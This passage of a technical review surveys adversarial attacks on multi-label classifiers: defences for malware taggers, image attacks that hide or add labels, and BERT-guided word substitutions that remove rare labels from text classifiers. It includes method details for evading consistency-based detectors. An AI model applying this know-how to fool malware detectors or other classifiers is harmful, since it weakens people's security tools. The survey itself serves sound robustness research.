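Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $S$ can be any set of labels. The penalty uses the set with the largest combined effect. The factor $c_j$ multiplies the gradient of label $j$. The product $y_j h_j(x)$ is positive when the decision is correct and negative when it is wrong.

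The exponential determines how much each label counts. It multiplies the gradient by 0.14 for a correct decision with a margin of 2, by 0.90 for a correct decision with a margin of 0.1, and by 2.7 for a decision that is wrong by 1. The original SAE assumes correct decisions, but a classifier in training makes many mistakes, and the exponential penalizes the most confident mistakes most heavily. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.01, which caps the factor at 100.

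They compared ARM-SAE with four simpler penalties:

- an L2 penalty on the size of the weights
- the nuclear-norm penalty from their earlier work
- ARM-Single, which adds up the length of each label's gradient separately and ignores whether the gradients point the same way
- ARM-Primal, which penalises aligned weight vectors in the last layer only and ignores margins

Each cell below gives micro-F1 and then macro-F1 under attack.

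| Dataset and budget | No defence | L2 | Nuclear norm | ARM-Single | ARM-Primal | ARM-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware, 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| Creepware, 0.2 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.22 / 0.25 |
| VOC2012, 0.1 | 0.49 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.31 | 0.56 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.36 | 0.61 / 0.38 |
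| VOC2012, 1 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.27 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.23 |
| Planet, 0.1 | 0.41 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.22 | 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.53 / 0.24 |
| Planet, 1 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.08 |

ARM-SAE has the best score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is macro-F1 on Creepware at ε = 0.05, where the nuclear norm and ARM-Primal both reach 0.43 and ARM-SAE reaches 0.42. That difference is too small to mean much. For a label with five true cases in the test set and no false positives, detecting four cases instead of five lowers macro-F1 by about 0.007.

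ARM-SAE also beats ARM-Single in every comparison, by 0.02 to 0.09. ARM-Single uses the same gradients and exponential, so considering the labels' directions together seems to help. However, the results have no error bars or repeated runs. None of the defences gets close to the clean scores, and the best micro-F1 at the larger budgets is only 0.30.

The comparison also leaves out adversarial training, a standard defence. Yang and colleagues had tested it on the same datasets and found that, on its own, it reduced the number of flipped labels much less than a strong nuclear-norm penalty did. But it barely changed scores on clean data, while strong regularisation lowered them considerably. They didn't report F1 under attack for adversarial training.

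### The cost on unperturbed inputs

The researchers tested ARM-SAE on Creepware with increasingly strong penalties and reported F1 with and without the attack at ε = 0.05.

| Penalty λ | Clean micro-F1 | Clean macro-F1 | Attacked micro-F1 | Attacked macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 0.000001 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
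| 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The strongest penalty lowers clean micro-F1 by 0.06 and clean macro-F1 by 0.20. Under attack, it raises micro-F1 by 0.19 but macro-F1 by only 0.09. At λ = 0.000001, clean macro-F1 has already dropped by 0.10, while clean micro-F1 is almost unchanged.

A loss of 0.20 in macro-F1 over 16 labels is equivalent to about three labels falling from a perfect score to zero. Since micro-F1 barely moved, the losses almost certainly fell on labels with few true cases and few positive predictions. This is better evidence of harm to rare labels than any of the Creepware results for attacks without a defence, but here the defence caused the harm.

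Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. A rough way to estimate this is to average the clean and attacked scores in proportion to the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. By micro-F1, the strongest penalty then pays off once about 24% of inputs are attacks. By macro-F1, it takes about 69%. (F1 on a mixed set of inputs isn't exactly this average, so the thresholds are approximate.)

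The defence also widens the gap between micro-F1 and macro-F1. With the strongest penalty, the gap is 0.24 on clean inputs and 0.11 under attack, compared with 0.10 and 0.01 without a defence. Someone who saw only the defended classifier's scores under attack might blame the attack for a gap that was already there. Relative losses would mislead in the opposite direction. The attack removes 24% of the defended classifier's micro-F1 but only 9% of its macro-F1, which makes the rare labels look very robust, although the classifier has probably stopped detecting some of them.

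A likely reason is that the penalty applies to every training input, while learning a rare label reduces the classification loss on only a few. If a label is present in 1% of apps, its gradient can still add to the penalty on every app. Training can then reduce the total loss most easily by making the classifier's output for that label less sensitive to the input.

The nuclear-norm penalty has a similar effect in tests that go beyond the three main datasets. Yang and colleagues also used Genbase, a set of 662 proteins with 27 labels, and ResNet-50, a second image network. With the strongest penalty they tried, the clean scores changed as follows:

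| Dataset and classifier | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Share of micro-F1 lost | Share of macro-F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware, linear | 0.76 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.11 | 38% | 83% |
| Genbase, linear | 0.99 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.21 | 36% | 71% |
| VOC2012, ResNet-50 | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.26 | 18% | 62% |
| Planet, ResNet-50 | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 9% | 38% |

Milder penalties can leave F1 almost unchanged. At λ = 0.01, the Inception-V3 classifiers kept a micro-F1 of 0.82 on both image datasets, and macro-F1 fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 on VOC2012 and from 0.36 to 0.35 on Planet. GASE also flipped about a fifth fewer labels at this setting. Macro-F1 collapsed at the next setting, λ = 0.1.

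These clean scores also matter when comparing defences. On Creepware, ARM-SAE's attacked scores at ε = 0.05 match those in the row with the strongest penalty, so its lead in micro-F1 appears to come with the full 0.20 drop in clean macro-F1. The researchers give no clean scores for the rival defences in that comparison, or for ARM-SAE on images. A fairer test would set each penalty so that all the classifiers had the same clean macro-F1, then compare them under attack.

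### Malware tags are hard to predict even without an attack

Creepware's clean macro-F1 of 0.66 is high for malware labels. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark of more than 3.2 million malicious and harmless files, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. Malicious files can have several tags at once, such as "ransomware" and "worm". The benchmark's classifiers are boosted decision trees that learn each tag separately. They train on files from one year and are tested on files from the following 12 weeks.

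| Kind of tag | Number of tags | Average precision over tags | Average recall over tags | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 92 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| File property | 20 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Packer (a tool that compresses or disguises a program) | 32 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Exploited vulnerability | 46 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Threat group | 6 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Behaviour tags are the closest match to Creepware's surveillance labels, but their macro-F1 is only 0.13, so an attack can't lower it much. The classifiers detect about half the true cases of a typical behaviour but also report it for far too many other files. As a result, many rare tags already have the kind of false positives that a showing attack would create.

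Joyce and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to scarce training data for many tags and to the difficulty of the tasks. They had dropped tags with fewer than 10 training examples, so the average excludes the rarest labels. They also did not tune the models, so a better classifier could score higher.

Malware family classification shows the effect of rarity more directly, though each file belongs to only one family. A classifier for 2,358 families has an F1 of 0.44 when all families count equally and 0.67 when each is weighted by its number of files.

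Some of the false positives on behaviour tags may be correct. The tags come from ClarAVy, a program that combines the verdicts of many antivirus products. In *MalDICT*, Joyce, Raff and colleagues (2023) checked ClarAVy against the behaviour tags of another dataset. When ClarAVy required five independent products to agree, 97% of its tags matched, but it found only 25% of the tags in that dataset. If EMBER2024's tags are similarly incomplete, recognising a behaviour that they omit can lower a classifier's score. An attack that hid that behaviour from the classifier would then count as correcting a mistake.

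MalDICT has its own 75 behaviour tags, and its two baseline classifiers reach a micro-F1 of 0.27 and 0.56 on them without an attack. MalDICT reports no macro-F1 and EMBER2024 reports no micro-F1 for its tags, so neither can be compared with Creepware's gap of 0.10 between the two scores without an attack. MalDICT also excludes behaviours with fewer than 1,000 examples, and Creepware has fewer than 1,000 apps in total.

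Differences in how researchers split the data probably explain part of the contrast with Creepware. EMBER2024 tests classifiers on files newer than the training data, and MalDICT's behaviour test does the same over nearly five years. Yang's team split the Creepware apps at random, so closely related apps can end up in both the training and test sets. Their classifier might do considerably worse on spyware released later, even without an attack.

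### Newer tests on images and malware

Linear support vector machines and Inception-V3 are old models, so the 2021 scores are a poor guide to how current classifiers would perform under attack. Researchers have since attacked newer image models on multi-label data, but not always with comparable metrics. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) covers versions of CLIP, a model that labels images by comparing them with written descriptions. The researchers trained these versions on perturbed images, then attacked them with 100-step PGD on MS-COCO photographs, using perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255.

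These results use F1@3, which takes the three highest-scoring labels for each image. Since the model always reports three labels, an attack can add a false label only by displacing another. Micro-F1 and macro-F1 with ordinary thresholds let the number of labels vary, so the F1@3 results can't show whether the pattern on VOC2012 would recur.

As of December 2026, no attack on a multi-label malware tagger appears to have been published since the 2021 Creepware experiment. Newer studies tend to cover multi-label tagging or adversarial attacks, but not both. *Multi-label Classification for Android Malware Based on Active Learning* (2024) compares 70 combinations of algorithms on unaltered apps, with six behaviour labels. Its hand-labelled set has only 180 apps, 30 of them for testing. The researchers note that a label with two test cases can only have a result of 0%, 50% or 100%.

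*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines how the effect of feature-space attacks on Android malware detectors changes as the training data ages. These detectors don't assign behaviour labels.

Košťál and Jureček's data comes closest to what a new multi-label test would need, though the classifiers in their own experiments only separate malicious files from harmless ones. Their altered Windows files include a set sorted into 14 types of malware, such as spyware and droppers (programs that install other malware), and some of the original files belong to more than one type. A researcher could run a multi-label classifier on the original and altered files and compare the F1 scores for each type.

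Their work also suggests that a multi-label classifier trained on newer data might be harder to attack than the Creepware one. The EMBER2024 detector recognised 97.6% of the original files in the set sorted by family, compared with 42.1% for the older EMBER detector, and attacks that targeted the newer detector had relatively low success rates.

Even this dataset would be of limited use for studying rare labels, because its source collection left out every type with fewer than 1,000 samples. Košťál and Jureček also did not check that the altered programs still work, so some of the original labels may no longer apply.

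## Experiments that attack chosen labels in images

Researchers could test the claim about rare labels directly by attacking a rare and a common label in the same way and comparing the perturbations needed. The image studies rarely do this, and most pick targets at random or average the results over all labels. In the best-known pair of named targets, one attack hides a common label and the other shows a rare one.

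### Hiding "person" and showing "sheep"

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *When Measures are Unreliable*, credit Song and colleagues with the first study of adversarial attacks on multi-label classifiers. To change the labels in a set $A$ and preserve those in $B$, Song's ML-CW attack minimizes

$$\|r\| + \lambda \sum_{j \in A \cup B} \max\left(0,\; s_j\,(t_j - f_j(x+r))\right),$$

where $s_j$ is +1 if the attacker wants label $j$ reported and −1 otherwise. A label adds nothing to the sum once its score is on the wanted side of its threshold. The attack tries ten values of $\lambda$, which sets the balance between a small perturbation and a successful one. A second attack, ML-DP, treats the scores as linear, solves for the smallest perturbation that meets all the goals at once, and repeats.

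Two further attacks target systems that rank labels. Rank I only requires every label the attacker wants to score above every unwanted one, and sometimes an image already meets this condition. Suppose three labels score 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99, and the attacker wants to hide the second and keep the third. Both unwanted labels score below the third, so Rank I stops without changing the image, and the second stays at 0.98. Rank II also requires a hidden label to fall below the labels that were already absent, and an added label to rise above those already present.

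The researchers attacked an Inception-V3 classifier on VOC2012 and its predecessor VOC2007, which has the same 20 labels. They used only images on which the classifier got every label right. These are the VOC2007 results for the three strongest attacks, with the root-mean-square change per pixel value in grey levels:

| Goal | Attack | Change | Chosen labels changed | Other labels disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
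| Hide one random label and show another | ML-CW | 2.4 | 95% | 0.4% |
| | Rank I | 3.2 | 81% | 4.2% |
| | Rank II | 5.2 | 100% | 0.6% |
| Hide "person" | ML-CW | 1.6 | 93% | 0.3% |
| | Rank I | 0.1 | 2% | 1.2% |
| | Rank II | 5.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Show "sheep" | ML-CW | 1.9 | 92% | 0.3% |
| | Rank I | 3.0 | 17% | 0.4% |
| | Rank II | 3.5 | 85% | 1.8% |

ML-CW succeeded about equally often at hiding "person", the most common label in these datasets, and showing "sheep", the rarest, with a slightly larger change for "sheep". Because the two tests differ in both label frequency and goal, their results can't separate the effects of the two. Song and colleagues didn't test hiding "sheep" or showing "person". They chose their two targets to avoid running short of test images, since few photographs contain a sheep to hide.

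Rank II's lower success on "sheep" probably has little to do with rarity. The attack can rank "sheep" above every other label and still leave it below the threshold of 0.5, because most images have few high-scoring labels for it to outrank. The classifier is also an unusual test case because its training loss included a term to counter label imbalance, and its clean macro-F1 of 0.73 was slightly above its micro-F1 of 0.72.

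An ML-CW attack meant to reverse all 20 labels changed 95% of them on VOC2012 but only 45% on VOC2007. The published averages don't show whether the unchanged labels were mostly rare or mostly common. Song's team also found that saving the altered images as JPEGs undid much of the attacks' effect, though not always for larger perturbations.

### Why it is hard to change one label alone

Changing the target labels can conflict with keeping the other labels unchanged. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) measures this conflict on OpenImages, a photograph collection with 9,600 labels. The gradients for these two goals often pointed in nearly opposite directions. Mahmood and Elhamifar suspect that the model has learned spurious correlations between labels.

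The conflict arises because the label boundaries are aligned. In the earlier three-label example, A and B are both present with a score of 0.3, and their weight vectors have a cosine of 0.9. If an attacker who wants to hide A and keep B adds the two goals with equal weight, the direction that lowers A's score and the direction that raises B's largely cancel. Each unit of perturbation along their sum lowers A's score by only 0.22 and raises B's by 0.22, an increase the attacker doesn't need.

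Alternatively, the attacker can remove the part of the attack direction that would change B's score. A's score then falls by 0.44 per unit of perturbation, and B's stays the same. Hiding A takes a perturbation of 0.69, compared with 0.30 if B's score is allowed to change.

Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack uses this projection. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the labels to preserve and $\nu$ the sign of the gradient on the target labels. Each step starts from

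$$e = \varepsilon\,\frac{P\nu}{\|P\nu\|_\infty}, \qquad P = I - \frac{g g^\top}{\|g\|_2^2}.$$

The matrix $P$ removes the part of $\nu$ that lies along $g$. For small steps, this keeps the total loss on the other labels constant, but one label's loss can still rise while another's falls, so some of those labels may flip.

### Attacks that respect relations between labels

Preserving all the other labels can also make an attack detectable. If an attack hides "bicycle" in a photograph with no other vehicle, the classifier may still report "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" without reporting any particular kind of vehicle. In one of Mahmood and Elhamifar's examples, an ordinary attack on "bicycle" left both broader labels unchanged at every L∞ budget below 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Above 0.125, it also changed the unrelated label "person".

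A defender can use such contradictions by rejecting any prediction that breaks known relations between labels. Sun and colleagues cite 2022 work by Melacci and colleagues that uses this kind of domain knowledge to detect adversarial examples.

Mahmood and Elhamifar extend the set of target labels until the labels in the final prediction are consistent with each other. They arrange the labels in a hierarchy, mostly taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings. When the attack hides a label, it also hides each narrower label below it, unless that label falls under another broader label that is still present. It then moves up the hierarchy and hides each broader label that has no other narrower label still present. For example, if the attack hides "bicycle" in a photograph that also contains a car, "vehicle" can stay.

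They tested the attack on VOC and NUS-WIDE after adding broader labels, which brought the label counts to 35 and 116. The three classifiers were ML-GCN, which passes information along a graph of labels that occur together; ASL, which gives less weight in training to absent labels that are easy to rule out; and ML-Decoder, which uses attention to connect labels to parts of the image. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 (the L∞ limit), or about two and a half grey levels. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of attacks that changed a single target label, and the second is the percentage that did so without breaking the hierarchy.

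| Dataset and classifier | Attack on the target only | Target attacked, others held | Relation-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ML-GCN | 100 / 75.5 | 99.9 / 68.9 | 100 / 99.4 |
| VOC, ASL | 100 / 52.8 | 100 / 39.7 | 100 / 98.8 |
| VOC, ML-Decoder | 99.7 / 66.2 | 99.1 / 50.6 | 99.1 / 96.2 |
| NUS-WIDE, ML-GCN | 99.7 / 43.5 | 96.4 / 27.4 | 99.2 / 95.8 |
| NUS-WIDE, ASL | 100 / 50.0 | 100 / 35.5 | 100 / 96.1 |
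| NUS-WIDE, ML-Decoder | 98.8 / 56.4 | 73.6 / 30.4 | 95.1 / 84.9 |

The conflict between gradients hardly matters on VOC at this budget, since the attack that holds the other labels fixed still succeeds at least 99% of the time. It matters more for ML-Decoder on NUS-WIDE. On OpenImages, the same attack succeeded much less often as the number of target labels grew from one to five, even with a budget of 0.05.

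A defender who rejected every prediction that broke the hierarchy would catch 25% to 56% of the successful attacks in the first column and 31% to 72% in the second, but only 1% to 11% of the relation-aware attacks. So the new attack largely defeats a defence based on the same hierarchy. The main experiments don't include Melacci and colleagues' detector, and a defender could use relations that the attacker doesn't know about. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which would occur whenever a classification error on an unaltered photograph broke the hierarchy.

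These success rates are averages over target labels. If all 35 VOC labels count equally, an average of 100.0% means that attacks on every label succeeded at least 98% of the time. Rare labels were therefore about as easy to attack as common ones at that budget, though a smaller budget might have shown a difference. The average of 99.2% for ML-GCN on NUS-WIDE is less informative, because attacks on one of its 116 labels could have failed almost every time.

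For OpenImages, Mahmood and Elhamifar drew 100 random sets of target labels for each set size. A random draw from 9,600 labels probably picks many uncommon ones, so this experiment may have attacked more rare labels than any other here, but the published results don't separate labels by frequency. When the attack had one target, it also flipped 0.32% of the unrelated labels, or about 30 per image.

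In the hierarchy, a broader label is present whenever one of its narrower labels is, so it is at least as common. Hiding "sheep" in a photograph with no other animal therefore means hiding the more common label "animal" as well. An attack on "animal" must hide every kind of animal in the picture, including rare ones. Some OpenImages labels are not in the hierarchy, so the defence can't protect them, whether they are rare or common.

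### One reusable perturbation per label

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation can be added to many images. To hide any chosen combination of labels this way, an attacker would ordinarily need a separate perturbation for each combination, and 25 labels have 53,130 combinations of five. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2025) instead trains one perturbation per label and adds together those for the labels the attacker wants to hide.

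Adding separately trained perturbations together fails because each may stop working once the others are present, so the new method trains them jointly. For each label, it adds a mixture of the other labels' perturbations and then adjusts the label's own perturbation so that the classifier still gets that label wrong. It also penalizes changes to labels whose perturbations are not in the mixture, and keeps the perturbations at right angles to each other. The CMLUα version searches for the most harmful mixture, while CMLUβ draws mixtures at random.

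These are the success rates on 100 OpenImages labels, with the ASL classifier and an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels:

| Labels attacked together | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbation for each combination | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| Sum of separately trained perturbations | 97.6% | 29.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CMLUα | 92.2% | 66.7% | 39.4% | 39.9% | 32.3% |
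| CMLUβ | 97.3% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.2% |

CMLUβ nearly matches the method that trains a perturbation for each combination, but it needs a fairly large budget. For single labels on NUS-WIDE, its success rate was 97.6% at a budget of 0.05 and 38.5% at 0.01, where the image-specific attacks nearly always succeeded.

In the same experiments, doubling the weight on leaving other labels unchanged, from 15 to 30, reduced the share of those labels that flipped from 8.3% to 6.6%. It also lowered the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 85.5%.

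Mahmood and Elhamifar used 25 labels from NUS-WIDE, 40 from MS-COCO and 100 from OpenImages, because training a perturbation for every combination takes a lot of compute. The main paper gives no criterion for choosing them and reports only averages. The method is also a doubtful test of rare labels. It trains each label's perturbation on images that contain the label, so a rare label provides few training examples. A low success rate could come from a poorly trained perturbation, even if the classifier is fragile. Testing a combination of 20 labels also requires photographs that contain all 20, which favours common labels that often occur together.

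### Showing as many labels as possible

A showing attack doesn't need images that contain the target label, so it is easier to use on rare labels. In the nine-attack comparison, Liu and colleagues tried to make two classifiers, ML-GCN and ML-LIW, report 2, 3, 5, 9, 17 and more labels, up to the full set. ML-LIW was a copy of Song's Inception-V3 design. For three of the attacks, the table gives the share of images on which the attack made the classifier report every label in the dataset. MI-FGSM is a version of the iterative gradient attack that carries momentum from one step to the next.

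| Classifier and dataset | Labels | PGD | MI-FGSM | ML-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC2007 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| ML-GCN, VOC2012 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 81 | 0% | 83.2% | 99.2% |
| ML-GCN, MS-COCO | 80 | 68.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ML-LIW, VOC2007 | 20 | 0% | 1.4% | 44.8% |
| ML-LIW, VOC2012 | 20 | 53.3% | 97.3% | 42.2% |
| ML-LIW, NUS-WIDE | 81 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
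| ML-LIW, MS-COCO | 80 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MI-FGSM used a step setting of 0.01 and PGD used 0.002, so part of MI-FGSM's lead may come from larger perturbations. Liu and colleagues don't report the perturbation sizes that would settle this. A large step alone doesn't make an attack succeed, however. The one-step FGSM attack used a setting of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, but made ML-GCN report even two labels on less than 1% of the VOC2007 images.

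MI-FGSM had a 100% success rate against ML-GCN on MS-COCO, making the classifier report all 80 labels, including the rarest, on every test image. This result doesn't show which labels were easiest to add, because success depends on the number of labels reported and not on which ones appeared first.

The failures on ML-LIW would be more useful if the researchers had named the labels. On MS-COCO, ML-CW made the classifier report between 65 and 79 of the 80 labels on every image, leaving 1 to 15 unreported. I expect rare labels to be over-represented among the unreported ones, because van Thiel found that classifiers give absent labels lower confidence when those labels are rare. A list of the unreported labels would be enough to check this.

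The choice of test images may also hide problems with rare labels. Like Song's team, Liu and colleagues attacked only images on which the classifier made no mistakes. Their MS-COCO images averaged 1.64 labels, compared with the 2.9 that Sun and colleagues report for the training set. This selection favours simple images and excludes any in which the classifier missed a rare object.

### MLA-CoE: an attack that sees only the predicted labels

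In MLA-CoE, Chen and colleagues start by blurring the object whose label they want to hide, as described earlier. The attack then reduces the perturbation in three stages:

1. It searches along the line between the blurred image and the original for a smaller perturbation that still works.
2. It divides the changed pixel values into 1,000 groups and tries restoring a random three-quarters of each group. It keeps the restoration if the target label stays hidden and no other label changes.
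3. It divides the remaining changes into 50 groups and improves each in turn. For each group, it maintains 20 candidate patterns of which changes to keep, combines them to make new ones, and selects those that give the smallest overall perturbation. The number of groups grows as the attack proceeds.

The researchers compared MLA-CoE with two earlier label-only attacks, ML-LBA and ML-BA, on 100 images from each dataset. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries, including at most 200 to find the starting image. An attack counted as successful if its perturbation had an L2 size below 38.8, for 448 by 448 images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the success rate and the average L2 size of the successful perturbations.

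| Classifier and dataset | MLA-CoE | ML-LBA | ML-BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC2007 | 81%, 15.5 | 41%, 19.0 | 22%, 23.7 |
| ML-GCN, VOC2012 | 91%, 13.5 | 51%, 15.4 | 35%, 18.6 |
| ML-LIW, VOC2007 | 66%, 18.6 | 33%, 22.0 | 14%, 16.4 |
| ML-LIW, VOC2012 | 73%, 18.3 | 30%, 20.9 | 21%, 20.6 |

MLA-CoE succeeded far more often in every test, and usually with smaller perturbations. The only exception in size was ML-BA on ML-LIW and VOC2007, a result based on only 14 successful images. MLA-CoE's perturbations average only about 1 grey level per pixel value, but they are concentrated, with the largest single change typically about half the full range from black to white.

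Chen and colleagues also describe their attack as more query-efficient. The results support this in that the attack achieves more with the same limit of 10,000 queries, but they don't show how many queries each method needed for its first success.

For each image, the researchers randomly picked one of the labels present, so labels that appear in more images were likely to be targeted more often. Among 100 VOC photographs, "person" will come up many times and "sheep" perhaps once or twice, so the overall success rate mainly reflects common labels. Even with a larger sample, results for rare labels could be hard to interpret, because the attack relies on an object detector that the attacker trains on similar data, and that detector may also be poor at finding rare objects.

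### A comparison by group of labels

Sun and colleagues' own attack comes closer to a comparison of common and rare labels. It targets systems that report the $k$ highest-scoring labels, and pushes a chosen label out of the top $k$ while moving other correct labels up. Overall performance then falls less, which makes the attack harder to notice. The researchers report the average L2 size of the perturbations for four groups of MS-COCO labels, with pixel values from −1 to 1:

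| Labels to hide | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.23 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| Daily necessities, such as umbrellas and books | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Furniture | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Electrical equipment | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Hiding "person", the most common label in MS-COCO, required the largest perturbation at every $k$. At $k = 3$, the perturbation was more than twice as large as for any other group. An older attack in the same tests produced the same order at $k = 3$, with perturbation sizes from 1.58 for "person" down to 0.80 for electrical equipment. On VOC2012, hiding "person" also required the largest perturbation at $k = 1$, but the difference was small (0.78, compared with 0.76 for the next group).

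This is some evidence that common labels are harder to hide, but frequency isn't the only possible reason. A photograph may contain several people, and the attack has to hide them all. The test images also had more correct labels than the system could report, so the scenes were unusually crowded. Sun and colleagues grouped the other labels by topic, which mixes common and less common objects. A plot of perturbation size against training frequency for all 80 labels would show whether the pattern extends beyond "person".

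## Studies that measure robustness label by label

Text classifiers with thousands of labels allow a more systematic comparison because they have enough rare labels to attack in large numbers. Qaraei and Babbar (2022), in *Adversarial examples for extreme multilabel text classification*, attacked rare and common labels in the same way and reported the results by label frequency. Rare labels were much easier to remove from the predictions, even though the classifiers had predicted all the attacked labels correctly before the attack. This is the most direct evidence that rare labels are more fragile.

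### Two text collections with very uneven labels

The study uses encyclopedia articles from Wikipedia-31K and product descriptions from AmazonCat-13K:

| | Wikipedia-31K | AmazonCat-13K |
|---|---|---|
| Training documents | 14,146 | 1,186,239 |
| Test documents | 6,616 | 306,782 |
| Labels | 30,938 | 13,330 |
| Average labels per document | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| Average documents per label | 8.5 | 448.5 |

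The labels are extremely imbalanced, which these averages don't show. On Wikipedia-31K, the label "wiki" applies to more than 87% of documents and "wikipedia" to more than 81%, while a large share of the other labels have only a few training documents each.

Qaraei and Babbar attacked two neural networks, AttentionXML and APLC-XLNet. AttentionXML combines a recurrent network, which reads the text in both directions, with an attention layer that weights the words. APLC-XLNet adapts XLNet, a pretrained transformer. To save computation, it divides the labels into groups by frequency and trains on only some of the groups for most documents. This grouping could affect rare labels differently, so it helps that the study also includes AttentionXML, which doesn't use it.

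### Replacing one word at a time

Both classifiers rank all the labels, and the researchers count the top five as the prediction. A hiding attack succeeds if a correct label leaves the top five, and a showing attack succeeds if an incorrect label enters it. The attacker can see the scores but not the model's weights. To hide label $a$ in document $S$, the attack works as follows:

1. Mask each word $i$ in turn and record how far the label's score $g_a$ falls, which gives the word's importance $I_i = g_a(S) - g_a(S_{\setminus i})$.
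2. Take the most important word and ask BERT, a language model, for other words that would fit in its place.
3. Insert the suggestion that lowers the label's score most.
4. Continue with the next most important word until the label leaves the top five or the attack reaches its limit on changed words.

A showing attack follows the same steps but looks for words that raise the target's score.

The researchers attacked only documents on which the classifier had handled the target label correctly. This kept rare labels from looking fragile just because the classifier usually missed them, which is a problem when comparing F1 averages. They also grouped labels by training frequency and drew the same number of documents from each group. Each group had at least 100 labels on Wikipedia-31K, or 400 on AmazonCat-13K, that the classifier had predicted correctly at least once.

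Like any flip rate, this one over-represents the rare labels that the classifier had learned best, so rare labels as a whole could be even more fragile.

### Hiding labels is easier than showing them

The next table gives the combined results for all frequency groups. Hiding attacks could change at most 10% of the words. An automatic tool, the Universal Sentence Encoder, scored the similarity between the original and altered texts from 0 to 1. For the showing attacks, the researchers made the attacker's task easier by choosing documents that already had a label related to the target.

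| Model and dataset | Hiding: success | Words changed | Similarity | Showing: success | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet, Wikipedia-31K | 89.9% | 1.14% | 0.74 | 53.7% | 3.39% | 0.30 |
| APLC-XLNet, AmazonCat-13K | 85.1% | 1.95% | 0.68 | 16.3% | 5.27% | 0.11 |
| AttentionXML, Wikipedia-31K | 96.7% | 0.35% | 0.83 | 38.0% | 3.41% | 0.21 |
| AttentionXML, AmazonCat-13K | 84.4% | 2.20% | 0.67 | 12.1% | 5.20% | 0.08 |

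Without related documents, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on AmazonCat-13K and 37% to 49% of the time on Wikipedia-31K.

The average similarities probably count every failed attack as zero. For showing attacks on AmazonCat-13K without related documents, the average is 0.00, which makes no sense for texts with only 4% to 7% of their words changed. If failed attacks were counted as zero, successful hiding attacks had a similarity of about 0.8 or slightly more, and the successful showing attacks in the table had about 0.55 to 0.7.

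Qaraei and Babbar conclude that the classifiers are fairly robust to showing attacks. However, the attack may also be badly suited to the task. It uses BERT to find words that fit the existing sentence, which are unlikely to introduce a new topic. An attacker who could insert a whole phrase might do much better. The published results for showing attacks don't separate rare labels from common ones, so the evidence on rare labels covers only hiding attacks.

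On Wikipedia-31K with APLC-XLNet, replacing randomly chosen words hid the target label 90.1% of the time, about as often as replacing the most important words, but it took nearly three times as many changes. Many target labels may have scored so close to the cutoff that almost any small edit could remove them.

### Success by label frequency

To compare labels by frequency, the researchers used a stricter test in which an attack had to keep the similarity above 0.8 and change fewer than 10% of the words. They drew 200 documents per frequency group from Wikipedia-31K and 600 per group from AmazonCat-13K.

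With both models and both datasets, the success rate of hiding attacks was more than 30 percentage points higher on rare labels than on common ones. The paper plots each group's success rate but doesn't list the values. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large, because with 200 documents per group, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is at most about 10 points. The trend was similar when the researchers counted the top three or top seven labels as the prediction.

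One attack targeted the rare label "shorthand" in an article about Gregg shorthand, a system of rapid writing. APLC-XLNet originally ranked the label fifth. The attack replaced "executives" with "companies" in a passage about people writing their own letters on personal computers, and "shorthand" dropped to seventh, although the article was still plainly about shorthand. "History", which is not one of the article's true labels, moved up to fifth.

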